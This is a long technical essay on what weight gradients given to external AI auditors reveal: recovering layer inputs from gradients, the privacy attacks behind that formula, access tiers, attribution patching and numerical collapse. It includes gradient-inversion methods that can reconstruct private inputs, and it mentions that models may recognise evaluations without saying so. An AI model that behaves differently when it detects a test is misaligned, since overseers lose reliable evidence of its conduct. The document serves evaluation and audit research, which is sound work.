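# What a weight gradient reveals: layer inputs, backpropagated errors and the recovery of model weights

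## Linear layers, backpropagation and the kinds of access an auditor can be given

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, developers score each output with a single number, the loss, which is high when the output is poor. They then compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Together, these derivatives form the weight gradient. A training program uses them to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then discards the gradient.

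Weight gradients are of interest outside training because they depend on what happens inside the model. An auditor here is an outside evaluator who checks a company's model for dangerous abilities or hidden faults. The company usually keeps the weights secret from the auditor, but it can still run the model on prompts the auditor chooses and share some of the internal numbers, such as the vectors passed between layers, the weight gradients, or both. The auditor then knows the inputs but not the weights, whereas most research on "gradient leakage" studies an attacker who knows the weights and tries to reconstruct someone's private training data from a gradient.

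### The linear layer and its place in a transformer

Nearly all the weights of a modern language model sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes in a vector a of n numbers and puts out a vector z of m numbers:

z = Wa + b

W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, and b, the bias, is a list of m numbers that many models leave out. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of the entries of a, with the weights taken from one row of W. The vector a is the layer input, also called an activation, though researchers use that word loosely for almost any internal vector. The vector z is called the pre-activation because a nonlinear function often acts on it next. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. Without nonlinear functions between the layers, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

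The weight matrix W has far more entries than the vectors a and z. If a has 4,096 entries and z has 16,384, then W has about 67 million.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits a prompt into T tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one with a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) lists the linear maps in these blocks. The four in the attention block are the query, key, value and output projections. The first three turn each token's vector into three new ones. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first, and the output projection mixes the result. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a feed-forward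 block that acts on each token separately, with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. Many recent models use a gated version with three matrices, in which two linear layers run side by side and the product of their outputs feeds the third.

The model's last linear layer is the output projection matrix U, which is separate from the output projection inside each attention block. It turns the final hidden vector h at a token position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Here U corresponds to W, h to a, and the logits to z. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

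Residual connections and normalisation also sit between the linear layers. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so each block adjusts a running vector instead of replacing it. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. The usual method, given in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. A simpler variant, RMSnorm, drops the mean and the offset. Designs differ on where the normalisation goes; the one in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has it both before and after each block. When normalisation comes directly before a linear layer, the layer input a is the rescaled vector, so a no longer shows the overall size of the original vector.

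A linear layer applies the same W at every token position, so a prompt of T tokens gives each layer T inputs. Only attention moves information between positions.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

The forward pass runs the input through all the layers and computes the loss. Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. We write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and y for the target vector, which has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else.

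The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts at the loss and works towards the input, applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. At each linear layer it computes the backpropagated error d, the derivative of the loss with respect to z at one token position. At the output this has a very simple form:

d = p − y

To see why, let k be the correct token. The loss is −log p_k, which by the definition of softmax equals −z_k plus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_j is p_j. The derivative of the first term is −1 when j = k and 0 otherwise.

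In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, let h = (2, 1) and let the rows of U be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are then (2, 1, 3), and softmax gives the probabilities 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the first token is the correct one, the loss is about 1.41 and d = (−0.76, 0.09, 0.67). The negative entry means that a higher logit for the correct token would lower the loss, and the positive entries mean that higher logits for the wrong tokens would raise it.

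The backward pass multiplies d by the transpose of the layer's matrix, which is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, to get the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input h. In the toy model this derivative is (−0.09, 0.76). A small increase in the second entry of h would therefore raise the loss about eight times as fast as the same increase in the first entry would lower it.

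The same kind of step repeats back to the first layer, with some complications. Going back through a nonlinear function multiplies each entry of the error by the function's slope at that entry's pre-activation. For ReLU, the slope is 1 where the pre-activation was positive and 0 where it was negative, so no error passes through inactive units. At a residual connection, the error flows both straight past the block and back through it, and the two results are added. Attention carries errors between positions. If the ninth token attended to the fourth during the forward pass, part of the ninth token's error flows back to the fourth. In a language model that reads from left to right, d at one token therefore generally reflects the losses at later tokens too.

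The backward pass also computes the weight gradient G of each layer, which training needs. G is an m by n matrix that holds the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of W. For a single token, G is the outer product of d and a, so each entry of G is one entry of d multiplied by one entry of a. In the layer with 67 million weights, the 20,480 entries of d and a therefore determine all of G. For a longer prompt, training software normally returns one G for all T positions together, because they share the same W. If the calculation includes only that prompt, G is a per-example gradient.

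The formula p − y is for cross-entropy loss. Someone who could choose the loss could also choose d at the output. For example, if the loss were set to one token's logit, d would be 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

### Three things called gradients

The backward pass yields several different kinds of derivative, and the word "gradient" covers all of them.

A weight gradient is a derivative with respect to W and has the same shape as W. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a study of what outside researchers need from AI companies, Bucknall and Trager (2023) describe a researcher who observes the gradients of a given loss with respect to the weights, on a given input, without updating the model.

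An activation gradient is a derivative with respect to one of the model's internal vectors, and has the same shape as that vector. The backpropagated error d and the derivative with respect to h in the toy model are both examples. Evaluators can use activation gradients in latent-space attacks, which alter a model's internal vectors directly to find failures that ordinary inputs rarely trigger.

An input gradient is a derivative with respect to the model's input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points to attacks on image classifiers, which typically use the gradient with respect to the pixels to find a change that makes the system fail. Text is harder to attack this way because a token cannot be changed by a small amount. Attackers can, for example, optimise the vectors that represent the tokens and then look for real tokens nearby,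 or use the gradient to guide a search over possible edits.

Someone trying to fool an image classifier needs the gradient with respect to the pixels but does not need G. A company could give an auditor input gradients but no weight gradients and still truthfully call this gradient access. Because the narrower sense is more useful for comparing forms of access, "gradient access" here means permission to read weight gradients for inputs the auditor chooses and, where stated, for a loss the auditor chooses. "Activation access" means permission to read internal vectors at chosen layers and token positions, also for inputs the auditor chooses.

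### How published schemes grade access

The standard terms for auditor access come from software testing. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability only to submit inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers the entire system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is everything in between. Its most permissive form is what they call "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors can indirectly run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They also define a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documentation, source code, training data and similar material.

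*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the three colours as the basis for three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which also specify how much information and how many working days an evaluator gets. The two schemes classify the main forms of access as follows.

| What the auditor can use | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
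|---|---|---|
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Black-box | Black-box; AL1 |
| Token probabilities and logits | Grey-box (sampling probabilities) | Grey-box; log-probabilities at AL2, full logits at AL3 |
| Activations | Grey-box by definition, but techniques that rely on them need de facto white-box | Some in grey-box, full access in white-box; AL3 |
| Gradients | De facto white-box | White-box; AL3 |
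| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | De facto white-box | Grey-box; AL2 |
| Copying the weights | White-box only | No entry |

Activations don't fit neatly into either grey-box or white-box access. Casper and colleagues name "inner neuron activations" among the things a grey-box auditor might see, yet their table of techniques rules out latent-space attacks and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour) at that level. Charnock and colleagues also count some activations as grey-box, but leave them out of AL2, their grey-box level. AL3 includes activations in a single item that grants "full access to activations, gradients, and logits". An evaluator therefore gets both activations and gradients at AL3, and no level offers just one of them.

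Fine-tuning is also oddly placed, a level below gradients, even though gradient-based fine-tuning computes a weight gradient at every step. Presumably this is because the evaluator doesn't see that gradient. The company's servers can compute G and use it to update a private copy of the model, while the evaluator sees only how the changed model behaves.

Policy documents group the two together in the same way. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, says that evaluation teams and independent external evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including "model activations, gradients, logits" as appropriate. That list does not specify which gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts activations, attention patterns, gradients and embeddings in one category,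 "model internals", and the weights in a category of their own.

Some proposals separate activations from gradients, which are usually grouped together. Bucknall and Trager list parameters, activations and gradients separately, and they distinguish inspecting any of these from modifying it. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, set out the minimum access that external evaluators should receive in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), and its list included intermediate activations and fine-tuning but not gradients. Apollo argued for activations because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and the internal vectors could reveal this. This argument does not address whether gradients would have worked as well.

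The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different fields, so they don't fully specify what an auditor can access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but cannot see any of the model's internals. It is safer to specify which numbers the auditor may read.

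Until recently, companies had little reason to choose between those numbers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) still called external access insufficient and asked for evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. But a company that wants to offer auditors more than outputs while keeping its weights secret has to decide which internal numbers to release. That decision depends partly on whether weight gradients give an auditor everything that activations would, and more. Charnock and colleagues also warned that activations and gradients together make a model easier to reverse engineer, so the company needs to know how much easier the gradients make it to recover the hidden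 weights.

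## The case that weight gradients give an auditor the activations and more

An auditor who receives the weight gradient of a linear layer can often work out the exact vector that entered the layer. The gradient also contains the backpropagated error, which the activations do not supply. On this view, a company that hands over gradients also hands over activations, even if unintentionally. The argument is clearest for one input vector at one token position. Real prompts have many tokens, and training software adds their gradients together, which makes the individual inputs harder to recover.

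### From the chain rule to the layer input

Row i of the equation z = Wa + b is:

z_i = W_i1 a_1 + W_i2 a_2 + … + W_in a_n + b_i

The weight W_ij appears in this row and in no other, so changing it moves z_i and leaves the rest of z alone. It moves z_i at the rate a_j, because a_j is the number that multiplies it. The loss responds to z_i at the rate d_i, by the definition of the backpropagated error. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

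G_ij = d_i a_j

For the whole matrix, G = d aᵀ, where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row. Row i of G is the layer input multiplied by the number d_i.

The bias b_i also appears only in row i, with nothing multiplying it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to b_i is simply d_i. The bias gradient is therefore d itself. An auditor who has both gradients can divide any row of G by the matching entry of the bias gradient, as long as that entry isn't zero:

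a_j = G_ij / d_i

If a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with a = (2, −1, 3) and d = (0.5, −0.25), then the rows of G are (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 0.25, −0.75). Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives (2, −1, 3), and dividing the second by −0.25 gives the same vector. The auditor does not need to know W or anything about the layers before and after to do this.

Every row with a non-zero error holds a complete copy of a, so a layer with 16,384 outputs can return up to 16,384 copies. The repetition helps if the company rounds the numbers or adds noise to them. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, suggest averaging the copies. A plain average has a weakness, because dividing by a very small d_i magnifies the noise in that row. If the noise is mostly in G, a least-squares estimate is better, since it gives more weight to rows with large errors:

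a = Gᵀd / (d · d)

In the example, Gᵀd is (0.625, −0.3125, 0.9375) and d · d is 0.3125. Dividing the first by the second again gives (2, −1, 3). The method fails only when every entry of d is zero, because G is then all zeros.

### Where the formula came from

The ratio comes from privacy research. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending gradients, rather than their data, to a central server. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an earlier system of this kind could leak participants' data to an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. They proposed encrypting the gradients in a way that still lets the server add them.

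Zhu and Blaschko credit that work with the first closed-form attack, and state the ratio for a whole layer. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended earlier results for single neurons and single linear layers to networks in general. They showed that the input to a fully connected (linear) layer can be computed from the gradients, wherever the layer is in the network and whatever kinds of layer surround it, if the error has at least one non-zero entry. Newer attacks still use the same division. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) builds its attack around it, and adds that a neuron followed by ReLU must be active on the input, because otherwise its bias gradient is zero.

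The attackers in these papers want the input, while the auditor wants a vector from deep inside the model. The formula works equally well for both because it doesn't contain W.

Geiping and colleagues also compared reconstruction from gradients with reconstruction from activations, which is very close to the auditor's question. Other researchers had tried to reconstruct images from a network's internal representations, which are its activations. Geiping and colleagues concluded that reconstructing the image from the gradients is strictly easier for a classifier that ends in a fully connected layer. The gradient of the last layer already yields the representation that enters it, so someone with the gradients has that representation and the gradients of all the other layers as well.

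### Layers without a bias

Many language models leave out the biases, so the auditor gets G but no separate copy of d. Zhu and Blaschko note that removing the bias is enough to disable the simple attack, but the auditor is missing only one number. Every row of G is still a multiple of a, so the auditor can recover the direction of a up to sign. The scale remains unknown because, for any non-zero c, the pair ca and d/c produces the same G as a and d. The matrix in the example could have come from a = (1, −0.5, 1.5) with d = (1, −0.5), or from a = (−4, 2, −6) with d = (−0.25, 0.125).

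How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to do. An auditor comparing the directions of two internal vectors loses only the sign of the comparison. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, could give the opposite result if the sign flips. More gradients on the same prompt don't help determine c, but they don't add unknowns either. Changing the loss changes d but not a, so the same c applies to every loss the auditor tries on that prompt.

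At the output projection matrix U, the auditor can find c because the error under cross-entropy loss is known to be p − y. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that the gradient at one position is exactly the outer product of p − y and the final hidden vector h, and that both are available from the forward pass. In the toy model with h = (2, 1) and d = (−0.76, 0.09, 0.67), the first row of the gradient is (−1.51, −0.76). Dividing it by −0.76 returns (2, 1), apart from rounding. An auditor who can choose the loss doesn't need the probabilities, because if the loss is one token's logit, that token's row of the gradient is h.

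For a layer further down the network that has no bias, *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) gives a closed form for the input, which is row i of G divided by d_i. The divisor d_i is the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to the matching entry of the next layer's input and the slope of the nonlinear function between the layers. To find these two numbers, the attacker works backwards from the last layer, multiplying by each layer's transposed weights. The R-GAP attack does the same, as does the general proof by Geiping and colleagues for layers without a bias. An auditor without the weights can't do this, and has to fix c separately at each layer from something known about that layer's input.

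If a comes straight from an RMSnorm and the auditor knows the learned scales (gains), the auditor can work out the length of a, because dividing each entry by its gain must leave entries with a root mean square of 1 (ignoring the tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero). Suppose the input in the example came from an RMSnorm with a gain of 2.16 at every entry. The auditor would find that the row (1, −0.5, 1.5) must be doubled in length but still wouldn't know its sign, so a could be either (2, −1, 3) or (−2, 1, −3).

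Layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean and adds an offset, can settle the sign as well. Once the auditor subtracts the known offset and divides by the gain, the entries must average zero, and normally only one value of c achieves this. The gains and offsets are model parameters, so the company would have to disclose them, but there are only a few thousand per layer. In models that normalise just before each block, this method covers the inputs to the query, key and value projections and to the first feed-forward matrix.

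The second feed-forward matrix usually has no normalisation directly before it. If ReLU comes before it, no entry of a can be negative, which determines the sign but not the length. In the gated blocks of many recent models, the entries can have either sign, so neither sign nor length is determined. The output projection of an attention block takes in a mixture of value vectors, which are neither normalised nor restricted in sign. For these layers, the auditor would need one more number from the company for each example, such as any non-zero entry of a or d, which is a very small addition to the gradient itself.

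### How much information one gradient holds

For a single input vector, G has m times n entries but only m + n − 1 independent numbers. The first row takes n numbers, and each other row adds one, its ratio to the first. (If the first row is all zeros, any non-zero row can take its place.) The example has six entries and four independent numbers. The layer with 67 million weights has 20,479 independent numbers, one fewer than the total number of entries in a and d, and the bias gradient supplies the missing number.

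A company could therefore send the auditor a and d instead of the full matrix. The size of a gradient is also a poor guide to how much it reveals. G has the same shape as W, but 20,479 numbers can't determine 67 million arbitrary weights. This count doesn't show what an auditor might learn about W from many gradients on inputs chosen for the purpose.

### What the backpropagated error adds

The gradient also gives the auditor the error d, which activation access does not provide. One backward pass produces both a and d at every linear layer that the loss depends on. The activation a is the layer's input, and d measures how sensitive the loss is to the layer's output z. A small change δ in z changes the loss by about d · δ. In the example, raising the first output by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.0025.

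Identical activations can come with very different errors. In the toy model, h is (2, 1) whichever token is correct, but d is (−0.76, 0.09, 0.67) if the first token is correct and (0.24, −0.91, 0.67) if the second is. At the output layer, d adds little, because anyone with the probabilities can calculate it without a backward pass. Ran and colleagues do this to estimate which training examples influenced a prediction with forward passes alone. Inside the model, calculating d requires the weights of the layers above. An auditor without them must get d from the company or measure it by changing the layer's outputs one at a time.

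Interpretability researchers use such derivatives to save a great deal of computation. Their standard experiment, activation patching, runs a model on two contrasting prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records how the output changes. Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the derivative of the output score with respect to the activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and *AtP* (2024) both report that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together.

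An auditor with weight gradients could do a version of this for the neurons of a feed-forward block. Suppose the block uses ReLU and its layers have biases. On the first prompt, the gradient of the first matrix gives the error at each neuron's pre-activation. For an active neuron the slope of ReLU is 1, so this error is also the derivative with respect to the neuron's output. The gradients of the second matrix give each neuron's output on both prompts, because those outputs are that matrix's layer input. The auditor can then multiply the derivative by the difference in outputs to estimate the effect of swapping each active neuron's output, without intervening in the model. For neurons that are inactive on the first prompt the error is zero, so the method can't estimate the effect of switching them on.

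These estimates can be far off because they assume the network responds linearly to a change. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang split the error into a main term, which depends on the second derivatives of the output score, and a smaller remainder. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the nonlinear function at the neuron. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. An auditor therefore can't tell which estimates to distrust by examining the neuron alone.

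Repairing the estimates requires more than gradient access. Zhang and Wang compute the main error term by differentiating the gradient again, and a version that does this in five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. An interface that returns only weight gradients would not allow this calculation.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. An auditor would need permission to change activations to use this method. With gradients alone, an auditor can do a first screening of thousands of neurons with little compute, but would still want to check the important ones some other way.

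### Reading gradients as words

The logit lens can turn some of what d contains into words. It takes a vector from the middle of a language model, applies the final normalisation and the output projection matrix U, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers had used it on activations and weights before *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied it to gradients.

Each feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, so reading its gradient neuron by neuron would take 4,096 projections. But the gradient for one token is an outer product, so the neurons' gradients are all multiples of a single vector and one projection is enough. The vector with the right length for the logit lens is the layer input a in the first feed-forward matrix and the error d in the second.

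Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements paired with false answers, and ran one backward pass for each with the false answer as the target. They used GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B. For example, they used the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" with the target "Paris". At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the input to the first matrix at the last token projected to "Team". When the error at the second matrix was projected, "Paris" was the least likely token in the vocabulary. This is expected because training subtracts the gradient, which promotes the tokens ranked lowest in the error's projection.

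They describe the effect of a training step on the block as "imprint and shift", and both halves follow from the outer product. A step with learning rate η replaces W with W − ηG. If the layer then receives the same input again, its new output is:

z − η (a · a) d

In the worked example a · a is 14, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the output by (−0.7, 0.35). Every row of W has changed by some multiple of a, and the output has moved in the direction opposite to d. In the first feed-forward matrix, the update adds a scaled copy of the input to each neuron's weights or subtracts one, so the neuron responds more or less strongly to similar inputs. This effect is called the imprint. In the second matrix, the update moves the block's output towards the target token's embedding (its row of U), an effect called the shift.

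The direction of the shift comes from the output layer. Its backward pass multiplies p − y by the transpose of U, which gives a sum of the token embeddings in which the target token has a negative weight and all the others have positive weights. Residual connections carry this vector down to the earlier blocks, so the target's embedding appears with a minus sign in errors throughout much of the model.

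The imprint gives an auditor nothing new, since a is an activation that researchers could already read. The errors add information about where in the model a given correction would act. In GPT2-xl, Katz and colleagues found large errors in the early layers at the tokens naming the subject of the sentence, and around the second quarter of the layers at the last token. Elsewhere the errors were mostly close to zero.

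The direction of d was predictable enough that Katz and colleagues could edit a model without a backward pass, by substituting the target's embedding for d. On 1,000 CounterFact examples, this changed the model's answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods, but it did worse than one of them, ROME, on paraphrases and on leaving other facts unchanged. An auditor who knew U could therefore have guessed much of the direction in the upper layers. The size of the error at each layer is harder to guess, and so is its direction in the lower layers, where the logit lens is also least reliable.

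Katz and colleagues left normalisation out of their theory and did not study the attention layers. Katz and Wolf (2024) later showed in *Reversed Attention* that the backward pass through these layers implicitly computes an attention matrix of its own. They used this matrix to alter the model's forward pass without changing the weights.

The logit lens needs U, which an auditor without the weights doesn't have. The company would have to release U or run the projection on its own servers. The same is true of the J-lens, a newer tool that researchers already use for auditing. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept in the same direction as the output does, and this often fails in early layers. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix of derivatives, which makes the activations easier to read. Computing the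 matrix takes one backward pass per output dimension for each prompt.

### A direct comparison of the signals

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) is the best current test of whether weight gradients give an auditor more than activations do. Drechsel and Herbold compared activations, activation gradients and weight gradients on 15 tasks in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. A typical task contrasts two words that could fill the same place, such as "she" and "he". In the simplest method, they averaged the difference in the signal between the two words over many examples to get a single direction. They then tested whether the direction could detect the concept in new text, and whether adding it to the model's activations or weights changed the probability of the word.

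Activations worked best for detection, and weight gradients worked best for changing the model's behaviour. Activation gradients changed behaviour roughly twice as much as activations did, although most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers didn't select the best layer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how the loss responds to changes in the activations, and an auditor could get that benefit without the full weight gradient. The tests measured the effect only on the target word, so they don't show what happens over longer text.

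Part of the explanation is very simple. Before the model reads "she" or "he", its activations are identical in the two cases, because the text so far is the same. Drechsel and Herbold had to put the word into the input before activations could show any difference. The loss depends on the word straight away. For one vector, the difference between the two weight gradients is:

(d_she − d_he) aᵀ

The whole contrast is in the errors, and activation access at that position would have shown nothing.

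The detection result doesn't refute the claim that the gradients contain the activations, because Drechsel and Herbold scored new text with the raw gradient. An auditor who knows the scale can first divide out d and then run an activation detector on a itself. For a single vector with a non-zero error, this loses no information.

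## The case that weight gradients are no substitute for activations

A model computes its activations on every run, whatever it predicts. A weight gradient contains an activation only if that vector enters a weight matrix and the loss is sensitive to the matrix's output. Sometimes one of these conditions fails, and even when both hold, an auditor may need to change an activation as well as read it, or may get better results from activations than from the gradients that contain them.

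### Zero and very small errors

When every entry of d is zero, the weight gradient is also zero, and the auditor learns nothing about a. Under the standard training loss, this always happens at the last token of a prompt. The loss scores the prediction made at each token against the token that follows. Nothing follows the last token, and no later token uses its vectors, so its error is zero at every layer. An auditor with activation access can read those vectors, and would often want to, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to answer.

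In the last block, errors can also be zero at other positions. No information moves between tokens after the final attention step, so the feed-forward matrices get a nonzero error at a token only if the loss scores the prediction made at that token.

When the model confidently predicts the right token, the error is very small. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens has the final hidden vector h = (2, 1). It gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 and the other two 0.0007 and 0.0003. The error p − y is (−0.001, 0.0007, 0.0003), and the rows of the gradient of U are (−0.002, −0.001), (0.0014, 0.0007) and (0.0006, 0.0003). Dividing any row by its error gives (2, 1), so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient holds as much information about h as a large one.

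Computers round numbers, though. The 16-bit format bf16, common in AI training, keeps eight binary digits of precision. The largest bf16 number below 1 is about 0.996, and a probability of 0.999 is closer to 1, so it rounds to 1. The error at the correct token is then 1 − 1 = 0.

Whether the correct token's error rounds to zero depends on the logit margin, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define as the correct token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of about 6.9. The error rounds to zero above a margin of about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in the 32-bit format and 36.7 in the 64-bit format. These limits match the number of binary digits of precision (8, 24 or 53) multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, a rule given in *Property-Based Testing for Robust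 Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026).

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) introduced the name softmax collapse for this failure. It affects only the correct token's entry in d. Floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1, so the errors of 0.0007 and 0.0003 are stored almost exactly, and the computed d is (0, 0.0007, 0.0003). The first row of the gradient becomes zero, but the auditor can still get h from either of the other rows. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows that the rows of the output layer's gradient, which should sum to zero, now sum to h multiplied by the total probability of the wrong tokens. In the example the sum is (0.002, 0.001), a thousandth of h.

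The collapse does more damage to the backpropagated error d. The output layer passes down a weighted sum of token embeddings. The correct token should have a negative weight in that sum but is now missing, so the errors at lower layers point in the wrong direction. They still multiply the right layer inputs, so an auditor can extract the activations but shouldn't trust attribution patching or other methods that rely on the errors.

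The whole gradient disappears only if the wrong tokens' errors also become too small for the format. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) calls this underflow softmax collapse, to distinguish it from the kind that affects only the correct token. According to Barron and colleagues, it happens at a margin of about 88 in the 32-bit format. They consider the extreme margins in their experiments uncommon in standard large-scale training. A probability of 0.999 is not unusual, since a model can easily be that sure of the second half of a familiar name. But a company can avoid the problem at that level by computing the softmax in 32 bits, or by using Barron and colleagues' corrected formula, which sets the correct token's error to minus the sum of the other tokens' errors.

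An auditor who chooses the target can avoid small errors at the output in any format. If the second token is the target in the example, d becomes (0.999, −0.9993, 0.0003). Even after bf16 rounds this to (1, −1, 0.0003), the first row of the gradient is (2, 1). This works with the standard loss, where the target is the next token in the text, so the auditor only has to write an unlikely one. If the auditor adds a token to the end of the prompt, the token before it also gets an error.

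This reply fails if the company controls the text or the loss. For example, it might return gradients only for the model's own answers, which consist mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so many of the errors would be tiny. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning with a custom loss function as a separate permission from access to gradients, so a promise of "gradients" doesn't specify who chooses the loss. Activation access requires no agreement about the loss, because activations don't depend on it.

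### What a transformer block's gradients leave out

A weight gradient contains the input of its matrix and the error at its output, but not the output. The auditor would need W to compute the output. Many of the vectors in a transformer are therefore missing from the gradients or appear only in altered form.

The table below covers a block that normalises the running vector before attention and again before the feed-forward part, with a ReLU between the two feed-forward matrices. It assumes that the errors aren't zero and that the auditor can separate one token's contribution from the others'.

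| Quantity at one token | What the weight gradients give |
|---|---|
| Running vector before normalisation | At most its direction |
| Running vector after normalisation | The vector itself, as the input to the query, key and value projections and to the first feed-forward matrix |
| Queries, keys and values | Only the errors at these vectors |
| Attention pattern | Nothing directly; sometimes the auditor can infer it from errors |
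| Mixture of values from all attended tokens | The vector up to scale, as the input to the output projection |
| Neurons' pre-activations | The positive ones up to scale, because ReLU leaves them unchanged |
| Neurons' outputs | The vector up to scale, as the input to the second feed-forward matrix |
| Output of either part of the block | Only the error at this vector |

In gated feed-forward blocks, the gradient gives the product of the two side-by-side layers' outputs, but neither factor.

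The missing length of the running vector matters because each part of the block adds its output to the unnormalised vector. Adding (1, 0) to (0, 2) turns it by about 27 degrees, while adding the same vector to (0, 20) turns it by about 3. Both starting vectors are identical after RMSnorm, so an auditor who sees only the normalised vector can't tell how far a given addition would turn the original.

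The output of each attention or feed-forward part is the difference between the running vector after that part and before it. An auditor who knows the RMSNorm gains can recover the direction of both vectors, apart from the sign, but not their lengths. If the company disclosed the length and sign at each normalisation step, the auditor could also find these outputs by subtraction. This would take very few extra numbers, but the weight gradients don't supply them.

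Attention patterns are harder to recover. Each head in an attention block has its own pattern of attention weights over the earlier tokens. It computes these weights by matching queries with keys, and neither is an input to a weight matrix.

The attention pattern can be recovered indirectly in the last block if the loss scores only one token's prediction. At that token, a head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the error at the head's output is (0.4, −0.2). The errors at the three value vectors are then (0.28, −0.14), (0.08, −0.04) and (0.04, −0.02). Because attention weights add up to 1, these errors add up to (0.4, −0.2), and each one's share of that total is the token's attention weight. This works less neatly in earlier blocks, where errors from several later tokens are summed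 at each value vector. It also fails if several heads share the same values, as they do in many current models.

An auditor with weight gradients can still get the activation gradient of the running vector from the last matrix of each part, without asking for it separately. As long as no normalisation comes between them, a small change to that matrix's output has the same effect on the loss as the same change to the running vector it joins, so the error at the output is also the running vector's activation gradient.

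Activation access can also have gaps. If an interface returns only the running vectors, an auditor without the weights can't compute attention patterns from them. But the company can fill this gap by returning the patterns as well. With weight gradients, the positions of the weight matrices in the model determine which vectors the auditor gets.

These gaps can prevent an auditor from using existing tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separately trained networks that split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Drechsel and Herbold used pretrained SAEs for ten language models, and those for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 read the running vector after each block, before the next normalisation. An auditor who had only the normalised vector would give such an SAE inputs at the wrong scale.

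### Reading activations and changing them

Some of the most important experiments on a model's internals require changing them. Activation patching, for example, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In a standard example from the study notes *Causal Interventions*, the prompt describes John and Mary visiting a shop and John handing someone a drink, so the model should name Mary next. If a patch moves the logit difference between the two names in the expected direction, the activation at that place has a causal role in the answer.

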